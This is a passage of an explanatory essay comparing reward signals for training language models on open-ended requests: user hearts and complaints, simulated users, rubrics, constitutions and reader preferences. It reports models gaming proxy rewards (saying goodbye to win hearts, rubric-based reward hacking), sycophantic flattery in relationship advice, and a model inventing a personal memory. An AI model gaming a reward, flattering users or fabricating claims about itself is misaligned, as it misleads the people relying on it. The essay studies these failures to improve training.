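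| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. A rise of 28% means 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The 9.7% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship, where answers contain the least that can be checked.

The model learned to say goodbye because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to have one. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one user's greeting with a farewell, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their tone grew more cheerful, but the length of their answers hardly changed.

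Defenders of the view can fairly blame the goodbyes on hearts being a poor measure of satisfaction, since no user wants to be sent away. Han and colleagues themselves call hearts only a proxy. But defenders could say the same of any other signal, and in this experiment it took little optimisation for hearts to stop tracking satisfaction. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals. The researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract those penalties. For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. Both remedies let the judgments of annotators, whom the paper set out to replace, override the hearts.

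### Training on complaints

Jin and colleagues start from a different fact about WildChat. Praise was rare, but 26.5% of user messages were renewed attempts that contained some feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail. They outnumber praise by about 21 to 1. The researchers therefore used complaints as instructions for a better answer. Their first method has three steps:

1. A model finds a message in which the user asks for something to be different.
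2. The model rewrites the earlier answer to take account of it.
3. Training treats the rewrite, y⁺, as preferred and the original, y⁻, as rejected.

The training method, direct preference optimization, needs only such pairs. For each answer y, let Δ(y) be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives it and the probability the starting model gave it. Training then raises the average of

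log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. In words, the rewrite should gain probability relative to the original. A short summary of the user's tastes, called a persona, goes in with the prompt, so that the model learns which kind of user prefers which kind of answer.

The second method covers requests with no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them in light of the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The user hasn't judged any of these answers, so the score is a prediction of what someone with that history would like.

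Both methods worked well by the study's own measure. OpenAI's o3 simulated the user's preferences and judged the new answers against ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, a small Llama, won 32.5% of these comparisons. It won 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training on persona-based scores. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the starting one about 73% of the time.

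The control experiments suggest that the user played a smaller part in these gains. The model still reached 46.3% when it rewrote its answers without seeing the complaint, and 47.9% when the reward model scored answers without a persona. Training that used nothing specific to the user thus accounted for about 71% of the improvement from rewrites and about 82% of the improvement from persona-based scores. Filtering mattered even more. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data, and without this filter the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Some of the discarded feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request, so there were good reasons to drop it, but the filter rather than the users determined which feedback was used in training.

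The view that only the user can judge faces a further difficulty, because the WildChat users never saw the new answers. They were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with reconstructions by Llama before training. The final verdicts came from o3 and ten recruits.

### Simulated users who report their feelings

If real users react too rarely, a developer can simulate users who react every time. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Tencent, used this method to train a small model to give emotional support. Another language model played the user, with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it estimated how the reply would make this person feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the score fell to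 zero. The reward for the whole conversation was the final score divided by 100.

On a test of the same design, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that failed, scoring below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. Accuracy on a mathematics test dropped only from 77.8% to 76.6%.

Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulated user derives each change in emotion by a fixed procedure. But the score is still a language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel, so it isn't verifiable in the way a unit test result is. DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulated user in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to write responses that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. However, earlier work found that the scores correlate strongly with results from an established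 psychological questionnaire about relationships.

The simulated user's temperament greatly affected the results. The researchers built a harsher version that accepted 33% of the model's approaches, compared with 52% for the standard one, and was more reserved about its feelings. The model scored 66.4 when trained with the harsher user and 79.2 with the standard one. A version of the model that didn't reason before replying scored 19.8 with the harsher user and 61.7 with the standard one. A developer who trains this way has to decide, without input from real users, how hard the simulated user is to please.

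After training, the model also offered much more praise and what the researchers call deep empathy, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. The little advice it gave became better timed, since it lowered the simulated user's mood early in training and raised it later. Someone panicking the night before a presentation may want this kind of response. It also fits the model's instructions, in which the goal was to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to that friend.

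### What developers say they optimise

Public statements about products are more guarded than the research. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) plays down time spent and clicks. OpenAI says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects people to subscribe for the long run if ChatGPT helps them.

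These are measures of a product, and OpenAI doesn't specify in the statement what number it uses in training. It does say that, after withdrawing an update that had made the model too agreeable, it changed how it uses feedback and began working on measures of long-term usefulness rather than momentary approval. OpenAI also says that more than 90 physicians helped write rubrics for difficult conversations. The statement's closing test is whether the company's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, which makes a concerned third party the judge.

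Han and colleagues similarly recommend that Meta use the score for predicted hearts to help decide whether to release a new version, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that the score alone would mostly reward a positive tone. So even the researchers who argue most directly for the user treat satisfaction as one reward among several.

### What the reward would record for the café

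Suppose the assistant gives one of two replies to the user who is thinking of leaving a salaried job. In the first, it praises the plan and wishes them luck. In the second, it works out that they would have to sell 50 cups a day just to cover the rent, asks how many people walk past the door, and suggests running a weekend stall before resigning.

The user is more likely to give a heart to the first reply, which is warm and closes the conversation. The second ends with questions, which the models trained on hearts learned to ask less often. If the user answers the second reply with "ok, and what about the lease?", a grader that scores the user's next message would probably record a neutral 3 or substitute its own rating of the advice. A simulated user's emotion score would measure how the café owner felt after at most ten turns. None of these signals depends on whether 50 is the right number.

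Satisfaction does better on the parts of the request that depend on the user's own preferences. If this person's history shows that they like figures and dislike pep talks, a persona-based reward would favour the second reply, and if they say "be blunter with me", that settles how blunt to be. Satisfaction is also a good signal for the retirement poem until the party, but the user's pleasure on first reading only predicts how the friend will take it.

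Return visits cover a longer period, but Meta's measure stopped at day 14, and it takes years to learn whether a café will succeed. A user who signs the lease may return the following week to ask about coffee machines, while one who works out the finances and keeps their job may return to ask about something else. The measure counts both visits the same.

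## The view that written criteria should supply the reward

On this view, a developer should write down criteria for a good answer, have a model judge mark each answer against them, and use the marks as the reward. A user's return visit doesn't show whether advice about opening a café was sound, but someone who has run a café could list in advance what sound advice would contain. It would work out how many cups of coffee would cover the rent, mention the lease, and suggest a cheap way to try the idea before the user resigns. Each of these points is easier to judge than the advice as a whole, and two judges who disagree about the whole reply may still agree that it never mentions the lease.

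Scoring a reply on separate criteria also allows partial credit. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley contrast this with an all-or-nothing reward. A reply that meets two of six criteria earns more than one that meets none, so a model can learn from answers that are still far from good.

The other main argument is that people can read written criteria and argue about them. When an annotator prefers one answer to another, the label doesn't record whether accuracy, tone or length decided the matter. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the developer therefore loses control over each of these qualities. Meta's model trained on hearts learned to say goodbye, though nobody at Meta had decided that a good answer should. A rubric that rewarded farewells would need a line about them, which a colleague could notice and remove. Changing the standard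 is also easier, because the developer edits a line instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

### How Rubrics as Rewards works

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested the idea in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) on about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science. The paper was published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. For each question, a language model read the question and its reference answer and wrote a separate rubric. The researchers instructed the model to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, and it wrote 7.5 on average. The criteria had to reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality including common mistakes, and show how important each one was. Each also had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without medical training could apply it.

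One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric lists two essential criteria, applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. It classifies explaining why the first dose is only partial as important, and interpreting one of the laboratory values as optional. The last item is a pitfall, or common mistake, which in this case is failing to mention the danger of correcting the acidity too fast.

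For training, the researchers gave every essential criterion a weight of 1.0, every important one 0.7 and every optional one 0.3. Pitfalls got 0.9, and an answer earned those points by avoiding the mistake. A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, then decided for each criterion j whether the answer met it (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0). With w_j as the weight, the reward was

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whether the rubric has seven items or twenty. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. With a rubric, however, a language model decides whether each c_j is 1 or 0, so each mark is a judgment. *Autorubric* (2026) calls such rewards "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable".

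The model in training, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, wrote 16 answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The researchers also tried having the judge read the whole rubric, decide how to weigh its criteria, and give the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

### What the gain of 31% measures

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. The best version of the method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's direct ratings of each answer from 1 to 10, made without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

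The best version used the single rating instead of the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. Relying on the single rating slightly weakens the argument from openness, because people can read the criteria but can't see how the judge balanced them. In a smaller experiment, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights.

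Another experiment separates the rubric from the expert knowledge behind it. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | Score on HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
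| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Combining the two worked best, so a good part of the benefit came from knowledge that experts had already put into the reference answers. Still, the rubric written without a reference added 8.1 points, which is encouraging for requests where nobody has an ideal answer, such as a poem for a friend's retirement.

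HealthBench may overstate the method's benefit, since it also scores answers with rubrics and the judge was again GPT-4o-mini. A model that has learned to satisfy one checklist will probably do well on the next. The multiple-choice test avoids this problem, and the gain there was much smaller. The researchers also gave judges about 3,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a good answer with one that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the good answer more often when given the rubric, and small judges improved most. But the bad answers contained errors or lacked important facts, so the test provides little evidence about whether rubrics help judges choose between two competent replies that make different trade-offs.

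### Five criteria for the café

A rubric for the café request could look like the one below, which uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights. Reply A only praises the plan and the wish for more enjoyable work. Reply B is the one with the 50 cups a day and the weekend stall. Reply C is friendly and covers many topics but does no arithmetic.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out how many cups a day would cover the rent (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
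| Tells the user to check the lease and licensing rules (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a cheap trial before resigning (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids encouraging the user to resign before seeing the costs (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acknowledges why the user wants to leave the job (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 3.6, which gives

- A: 0.3 / 3.6 = 0.08
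- B: (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.6 = 0.72
- C: (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3.6 = 0.72

The rubric handles A well, the reply that users would be most likely to give a heart. A scores far below the average of 0.51, so training would make replies like it rarer. But B and C get the same reward, although C never mentions the figure that could make the business fail, because mentioning the lease and adding a kind word make up for the missing point. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to weighted sums for this reason. They use a statistical model from exam design that gives a criterion more influence if meeting it is good evidence that the whole answer is good.

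The same weakness can be dangerous in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces a reply that advises calling an ambulance only after 2,165 characters, yet a weighted sum still gives credit for that advice. When the researchers kept the criteria and changed only how they combined the marks, the appropriateness of the answers rose by 10.8 points and their coverage stayed the same.

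A developer could make the rent calculation compulsory, so that C scores zero. But the developer would have to know beforehand which criterion is decisive, and that depends on the user. A user with large savings may not care much about the rent. One whose child needs expensive treatment may care most about what happens to the family's health insurance.

The rubric also gives no credit for anything its author forgot, such as the owner's living costs. If the owner needs €2,500 a month to live on as well as the rent, the café has to clear €5,500, which means selling 2,750 cups a month, or about 92 a day. B meets the first criterion in full but could leave the user with a target little more than half of what they need. Models under training can exploit such gaps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical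 prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%.

An author who remembers more can add more lines, up to a point. No line in the table covers how much security is worth giving up for work one would rather do, and it isn't obvious how to write a fair one.

### Rubrics for writing

Rubrics for fiction lack the textbook support that medical rubrics have. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, nevertheless applied the method to creative and emotional tasks. The group, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University in China, gathered more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both, and used them to train a model called Rubicon. Their general rubric for creativity and empathy has only three criteria: the reply's connection with the user, the value of its ideas, and the quality of its composition. These criteria specify which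 qualities to assess, but it is doubtful whether a quality such as "profound insights" is any easier to judge than the reply as a whole.

Even so, with just over 5,000 training examples, the average on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 scored by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares Rubicon with the model it started from and also reports better open-ended writing, but worse results on instruction-following tests. Huang and colleagues had seen the same conflict when they trained only with rubrics for creativity and empathy, and scores on two tests of following exact instructions fell by about 6 points. They therefore trained in two stages, with instructions first and creative work second.

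One of the published rubrics, for a style called "plain narrative", calls for short sentences, concrete details, restrained emotion and a calm acceptance of fate, and it penalises clichés. The researchers illustrate the result with two answers to a question about when in its life the model had felt most alive. The untrained model replied that it has no such experiences and invited the user to share their own. Rubicon described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, during which its body was "a symphony of ache" and the mountain responded to it. The researchers offer this as an example of a more human style, but the prose is hardly plain and the memory is invented. The rubric covers sounding authentic at length but has no criterion for whether a statement about oneself is true.

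How somebody writes the rubric can make a large difference. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, had a language model build each writing rubric in three steps:

1. It proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the particular request.
2. It merges those that overlap and drops the marginal ones, which leaves 5 to 8.
3. It describes what each level of performance would look like, in terms a judge can observe in the text.

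The second step matters because two criteria for nearly the same thing would count it twice. The reward is the total score across the qualities divided by the highest possible total. Unlike Gunjal and colleagues, the researchers also gave the writing model the rubric along with the request, so it had the judge's criteria while writing.

On WritingBench, a test of 1,000 requests ranging from business documents to literature, their smaller model rose from 0.681 to 0.863 with the three-step rubrics and to 0.766 with rubrics written in a single step. Before reinforcement learning, when the model had only imitated good examples, the single-step rubrics did not help. It scored 0.719 with them, 0.725 without them, and 0.816 with the three-step rubrics.

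Four human experts who rated anonymised texts also preferred the trained model, giving it an average of 0.708 against 0.546 for the original. However, Zhao and colleagues had them use the same criteria and scale as the model judges. The result confirms that the model learned to meet the criteria, but it does not show whether readers who had never seen a rubric would have liked the texts more.

### Rubrics for research and everyday requests

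Research reports and practical requests have more that can be checked than poems do. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark mentioned in *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), grades research reports against criteria defined by experts. *EverydayBench* itself has 77 everyday requests, such as planning a trip or comparing products. Each has 7.6 success criteria on average, close to the 7.5 in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

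EverydayBench sorts these criteria by how one can check them. In one task, the user wants to rent a studio and the assistant recommends up to three. A program recomputes the monthly cost of each and compares it with the user's limit. A model judge opens the listing that the assistant cites and checks whether it supports the stated rent. The judge also scores how sensibly the recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. Only this last kind of criterion is a matter of judgment with no objective test. Separating the three lets a developer check the arithmetic without relying on a judge's opinion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites training results consistent with this approach, in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better together than either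 did alone.

The benchmark also limits how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. An answer passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of it scores below 3. The best assistants, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 54.55% of the tasks. The most common fault among the strongest systems was claiming more than the cited page supported.

The best evidence for dividing quality into written criteria is how well people agree when they use them. Two EverydayBench annotators used written descriptions to score 72 parts of answers, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.64. The model judge agreed with them almost as well, at 0.63. When annotators labelled the satisfaction of ChatGPT users, kappa was only 0.20. The gap between 0.64 and 0.20 is large, although the figures come from different tasks and scales, and the EverydayBench annotators also had the results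 of the factual checks.

The researchers achieve this agreement by measuring only whether the work meets the request. They explicitly exclude the user's satisfaction and any preferences the user didn't express, so an itinerary could pass even if the user would hate the holiday it describes.

### Grading against a constitution

A rubric can be tailored to one request, but a constitution has to cover every request, including those nobody foresaw. It therefore states general standards, and the judge has to work out what they imply for a particular reply. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a fixed list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) did worse than rubrics written for each question. A developer's constitution is much more detailed than that list, but the judge has the same difficulty applying general standards to particular cases.

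Anthropic used this method in a study of personal guidance published in April 2026. It sorted 37,657 guidance conversations with Claude into nine subjects, including health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). It then used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or merits support. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. Anthropic's examples of what to avoid include telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which is close to Reply A.

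The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, which implies that 3% of all guidance conversations were sycophantic ones about relationships, or about a third of all the sycophancy found. Users also argued back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did.

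To train newer models, Anthropic collected ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and made up relationship scenarios based on them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well the behaviour matched the constitution. Unlike training on heart reactions, this grading didn't use any user's reaction, so a reply could earn a good grade by telling the imagined user something unwelcome.

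Anthropic then gave the new model a deliberately hard test. It took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button, and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, so this makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and the rate also fell across the other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout.

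Anthropic doesn't claim that the training caused the drop. Many other things change between models, and the company had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new data for comparison. The halved rate applies only to these difficult conversations, not to ordinary use. Versions of Claude applied Anthropic's standards in both the training grades and the test, although staff checked a small number of the classifier's results by hand. Less sycophancy also doesn't necessarily mean better guidance, because Anthropic writes that its constitution also calls for honesty and respect for the user's autonomy, which this study didn't measure.

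### Who chooses the criteria

Using written criteria only moves the judgment from the person who reads the answer to the person who writes the list. The plain-narrative rubric is a clear example, since somebody decided that a good story accepts fate calmly. But developers who train on users' reactions also make such choices when they filter complaints or set a simulated user's temperament, and written criteria at least let others see what was chosen.

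In some fields, it makes little difference who writes the rubric. In medicine, rubrics written by people and rubrics written by a model from reference answers gave similar results, 34.8% and 35.9%. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compares rubrics from three companies' models on 200 examples and finds broadly consistent scores, though a version revised by people was generally stricter. These results are reassuring where experts mostly agree, but they are weaker evidence where experts don't, because models trained on much the same text may miss the same things.

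Anthropic's figure of 38% for spirituality is an example of how much can depend on who writes the criteria. Its classifier treats a willingness to push back as a good sign. Some believers who ask how to live by their faith may want an adviser who questions it, while others may reasonably want help from within it. A classifier built on a different idea of good spiritual advice could have produced a much lower rate from the same conversations.

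Openness is also only partial in practice. Users can't object to a rubric that a model wrote for their request if nobody showed it to them. A developer who took the argument for openness seriously would publish the general criteria and let users change the ones that concern them, such as how blunt the assistant should be. Developers could also copy a safeguard from EverydayBench, in which at least three people draw up the criteria for each task and have to agree at every step.

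Criteria also work better when they assess how an answer reaches its advice instead of what it advises. With a criterion such as "tells the user to keep the job", the developer would be deciding a question on which two sensible friends could disagree. Both friends could accept "works out how long the user's savings would last if the café earned nothing, and leaves the decision to the user". Criteria this neutral are much harder to write for the retirement poem.

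## The view that judgment should be learned from readers and human writing

People often recognise good writing without being able to explain what makes it good. The user who wants a retirement poem may be unable to write five criteria for it, but can probably tell at once which of two drafts is better. On this view, developers should train a model on readers' choices or the work of skilled writers instead of asking people to explain their judgments. The model can then learn standards that nobody has managed to write down.

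It seems a model can learn something from readers' choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2026) cites psychological research in which expert readers agreed closely when ranking creative prose and poetry, although other groups of raters agree much less.

Criteria written in advance can also miss what skilled writers do. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes rubrics that a language model wrote for judging one section of a scientific paper, such as the introduction. The rubrics became long lists of everything the section might mention, and human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. A section written by a model outscored the published original every time under these rubrics. Good human writing is already plentiful, so a developer can learn from it without paying anyone to label it.

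### Turning choices into scores

Training needs a score for each new poem, and a reader who picks one of two poems doesn't supply one. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every poem has a score r, and that the chance of a reader preferring poem A to poem B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose poem A mentions the friend's fishing trips and poem B is a stock rhyme about golden years. If a reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, the chance that a reader prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.50, and a 2-point lead for A would give 0.88.

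The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair that a reader has judged, training reduces the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected). Suppose the model gives A a 0.73 probability of beating B. If the reader chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and training adjusts the scores only slightly. If the reader chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's almost three times as strongly. If 80 readers in 100 prefer A, the scores settle at a difference of log(80/20) = 1.39. The more evenly readers are split, the smaller the gap, and a poem that some people love and others hate gets a middling score.

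### What Reddit readers chose

Fein and colleagues took their comparisons from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Of two stories, the one with more upvotes counts as the winner. Upvotes also depend on things other than quality, so the researchers used several filters:

- Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%.
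- The winner had to be the newer story, because older stories have had more time to collect votes.
- Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

The filtering left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing. It mattered more than the amount of data. The researchers also trained small reward models on two less strictly filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting time and at 70% without length balancing.

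The best Bradley-Terry model picked the winner in 78% of the test pairs. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% with only a prompt, and the larger models from OpenAI and DeepSeek reached about 70%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model may match the Bradley-Terry model.

The researchers also trained models that write their answer, "A" or "B". These did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model when they wrote only the letter, but accuracy fell to 72% when they first wrote out reasoning learned from GPT-4.1. This fits the idea that readers' taste is hard to put into words.

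The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist or surprising humour. In one 50-word winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her "microphone", pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. A statistical analysis of the pairs also linked winning to characters' inner thoughts and witty or dark dialogue, and losing to long passages of world-building. These are real literary preferences, but they come from one forum, and a model trained to satisfy them might well put a twist in the retirement poem.

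The online study tested whether the reward model also works on stories written by language models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model rated one story best and one worst for each prompt. Without knowing the scores, 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain then compared the two. They preferred the story it had rated best 56.4% of the time.

This result, which Fein and colleagues take as confirmation, is weak evidence. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than almost any other two, yet 56.4% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of only 0.26. The stories may have been too alike for readers to have strong preferences. But a reward used in training has to distinguish between similar stories from the same model.

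### Expert judgments and models that give reasons

Chakrabarty and colleagues collected edits by expert writers instead of relying on Reddit upvotes, which anyone can give. They built benchmarks from these edits and from other texts, mostly written by models, that experts had labelled. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five of these benchmarks. On four, it picked the preferred text between 47% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance. On the fifth, it did so 67% of the time.

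A reward model that had learned popular taste was therefore almost useless for most of these judgments. Expert and lay readers may disagree, but differences between the texts could also explain the result. Reddit users had compared whole stories by people, while the benchmarks mostly use edited drafts by models. A direct test would have both groups judge the same pairs. Either way, developers can't assume that a reward model trained on one kind of reader and text will work on another.

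*Rewarding Creativity*, a project at Alibaba, started from experts. Professional screenwriters read more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations and chose the better one in each, without giving reasons. The researchers wanted a generative reward model, which writes an analysis of plot, character and originality before it gives a verdict. They trained it in two steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair, once in each order. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdicts matched the screenwriter's both times, and trained the model to imitate them.
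2. The model then practised on the other pairs, earning +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers added pairs on which several commercial models agreed.

On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62.0%, Gemini 60.0%, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size 54.1%.

These results seem to contradict LitBench, where giving reasons made judgments worse. Part of the explanation may be that the LitBench models only imitated GPT-4.1's reasons, while Alibaba's model was also trained until its reasoning led to the right verdict, which added 5 points. The Bradley-Terry model was also a weak baseline. With 500 pairs, its 54.1% is barely distinguishable from guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence of what such a model could do with tens of thousands of human choices. The reasons are Gemini's plausible explanations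 of the experts' choices, not the experts' own, and Gemini matched the screenwriters in both orders on only about a third of the pairs.

The reward was nonetheless useful in training. Human annotators compared stories for 300 new prompts. They preferred the model trained on this reward to its starting point in 72.4% of cases and preferred the starting point in 17.5%, with the rest tied. The trained model won 59.1% of comparisons against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 25.4%. The most informative comparison changed only the reward model, and annotators preferred the version trained with the generative reward over the one trained with Bradley-Terry scores 62.7% of the time.

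### Scoring by tournament

A generative reward model that compares two stories still doesn't give either one a score. Tournaments are a way to get scores from comparisons. In *ArenaRL* (2026), the answers that a model writes to one request compete with each other, and each earns

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answers and the best has rank 0. With five retirement poems, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Their average is always 0.5, even if every poem gets better. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which uses a similar method for long reports, warns that its reward curve can't show when training has converged, because the opponents keep changing.

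*Tournament Style RL* scores each new answer against a fixed set of reference answers. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of references that range from poor to good, and rank them. A judge then compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. A poem that beats three of five references earns 0.6, and will earn the same later in training if the judge is consistent. An occasional mistake by the judge changes the score only a little. On four subjective tasks and with two models, this method gave better results than existing ones, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

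A tournament organises comparisons made by an automatic judge, so whether the reward reflects human taste depends on how that judge was trained and who ranked the references.

### Rewarding a plan that predicts the real chapter

A developer can use the human text itself instead of asking readers to choose. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) does this with novels. A model reads an outline of a book, summaries of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a second, frozen model predict the chapter the author actually wrote.

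Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The improvement from a plan is

I = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100.

If a plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter from 20 to 19.7, the improvement I is 1.5%. Improvements of 2% or more get a reward of 1, those from 1% to 2% get 0.9, those from 0.05% to 1% get 0.5, and anything less gets 0. The thresholds are low because the task is hard. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter very slightly harder to predict.

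Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and took 1,004 chapters from 22 of them for training. People who work in creative writing compared chapters based on four other books. The estimated probability that they preferred a chapter written from the trained model's plan was 76.5% against a chapter written without a plan, and 64.7% against one written from a plan the same model made before training. Each comparison rests on only 20 judgments, so the second result could easily be due to chance.

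The experiment also included a model trained only to imitate the real chapters. It repeated itself badly, and the judges preferred the untrained model to it 85% of the time. Verma recommends imitating good examples for requests whose answers can't be checked, but a thousand chapters seem too few for that. The plan-based reward produced better results from the same books. However, it trained only the planning, and the original model still wrote the prose. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to any of the models' versions.

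### Rewarding answers that make a reference more likely

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to writing in general, to avoid the biases of model judges. The model writes several answers to a request, each after some reasoning. For each one, the researchers calculate how probable a reference answer becomes when it follows that reasoning and answer. The main reward is the share of the other answers that made the reference answer less probable. In a group of 16, an answer that beats 12 of the other 15 earns 0.8.

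A second reward counts the steps in the reasoning that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and also make the reference more probable. Each additional step adds less to the reward, so that the model doesn't fill its reasoning with second thoughts. On its own, this reward lowered the score on a creative-writing test from 71.9 to 68.6, while the two rewards together raised it to 72.9.

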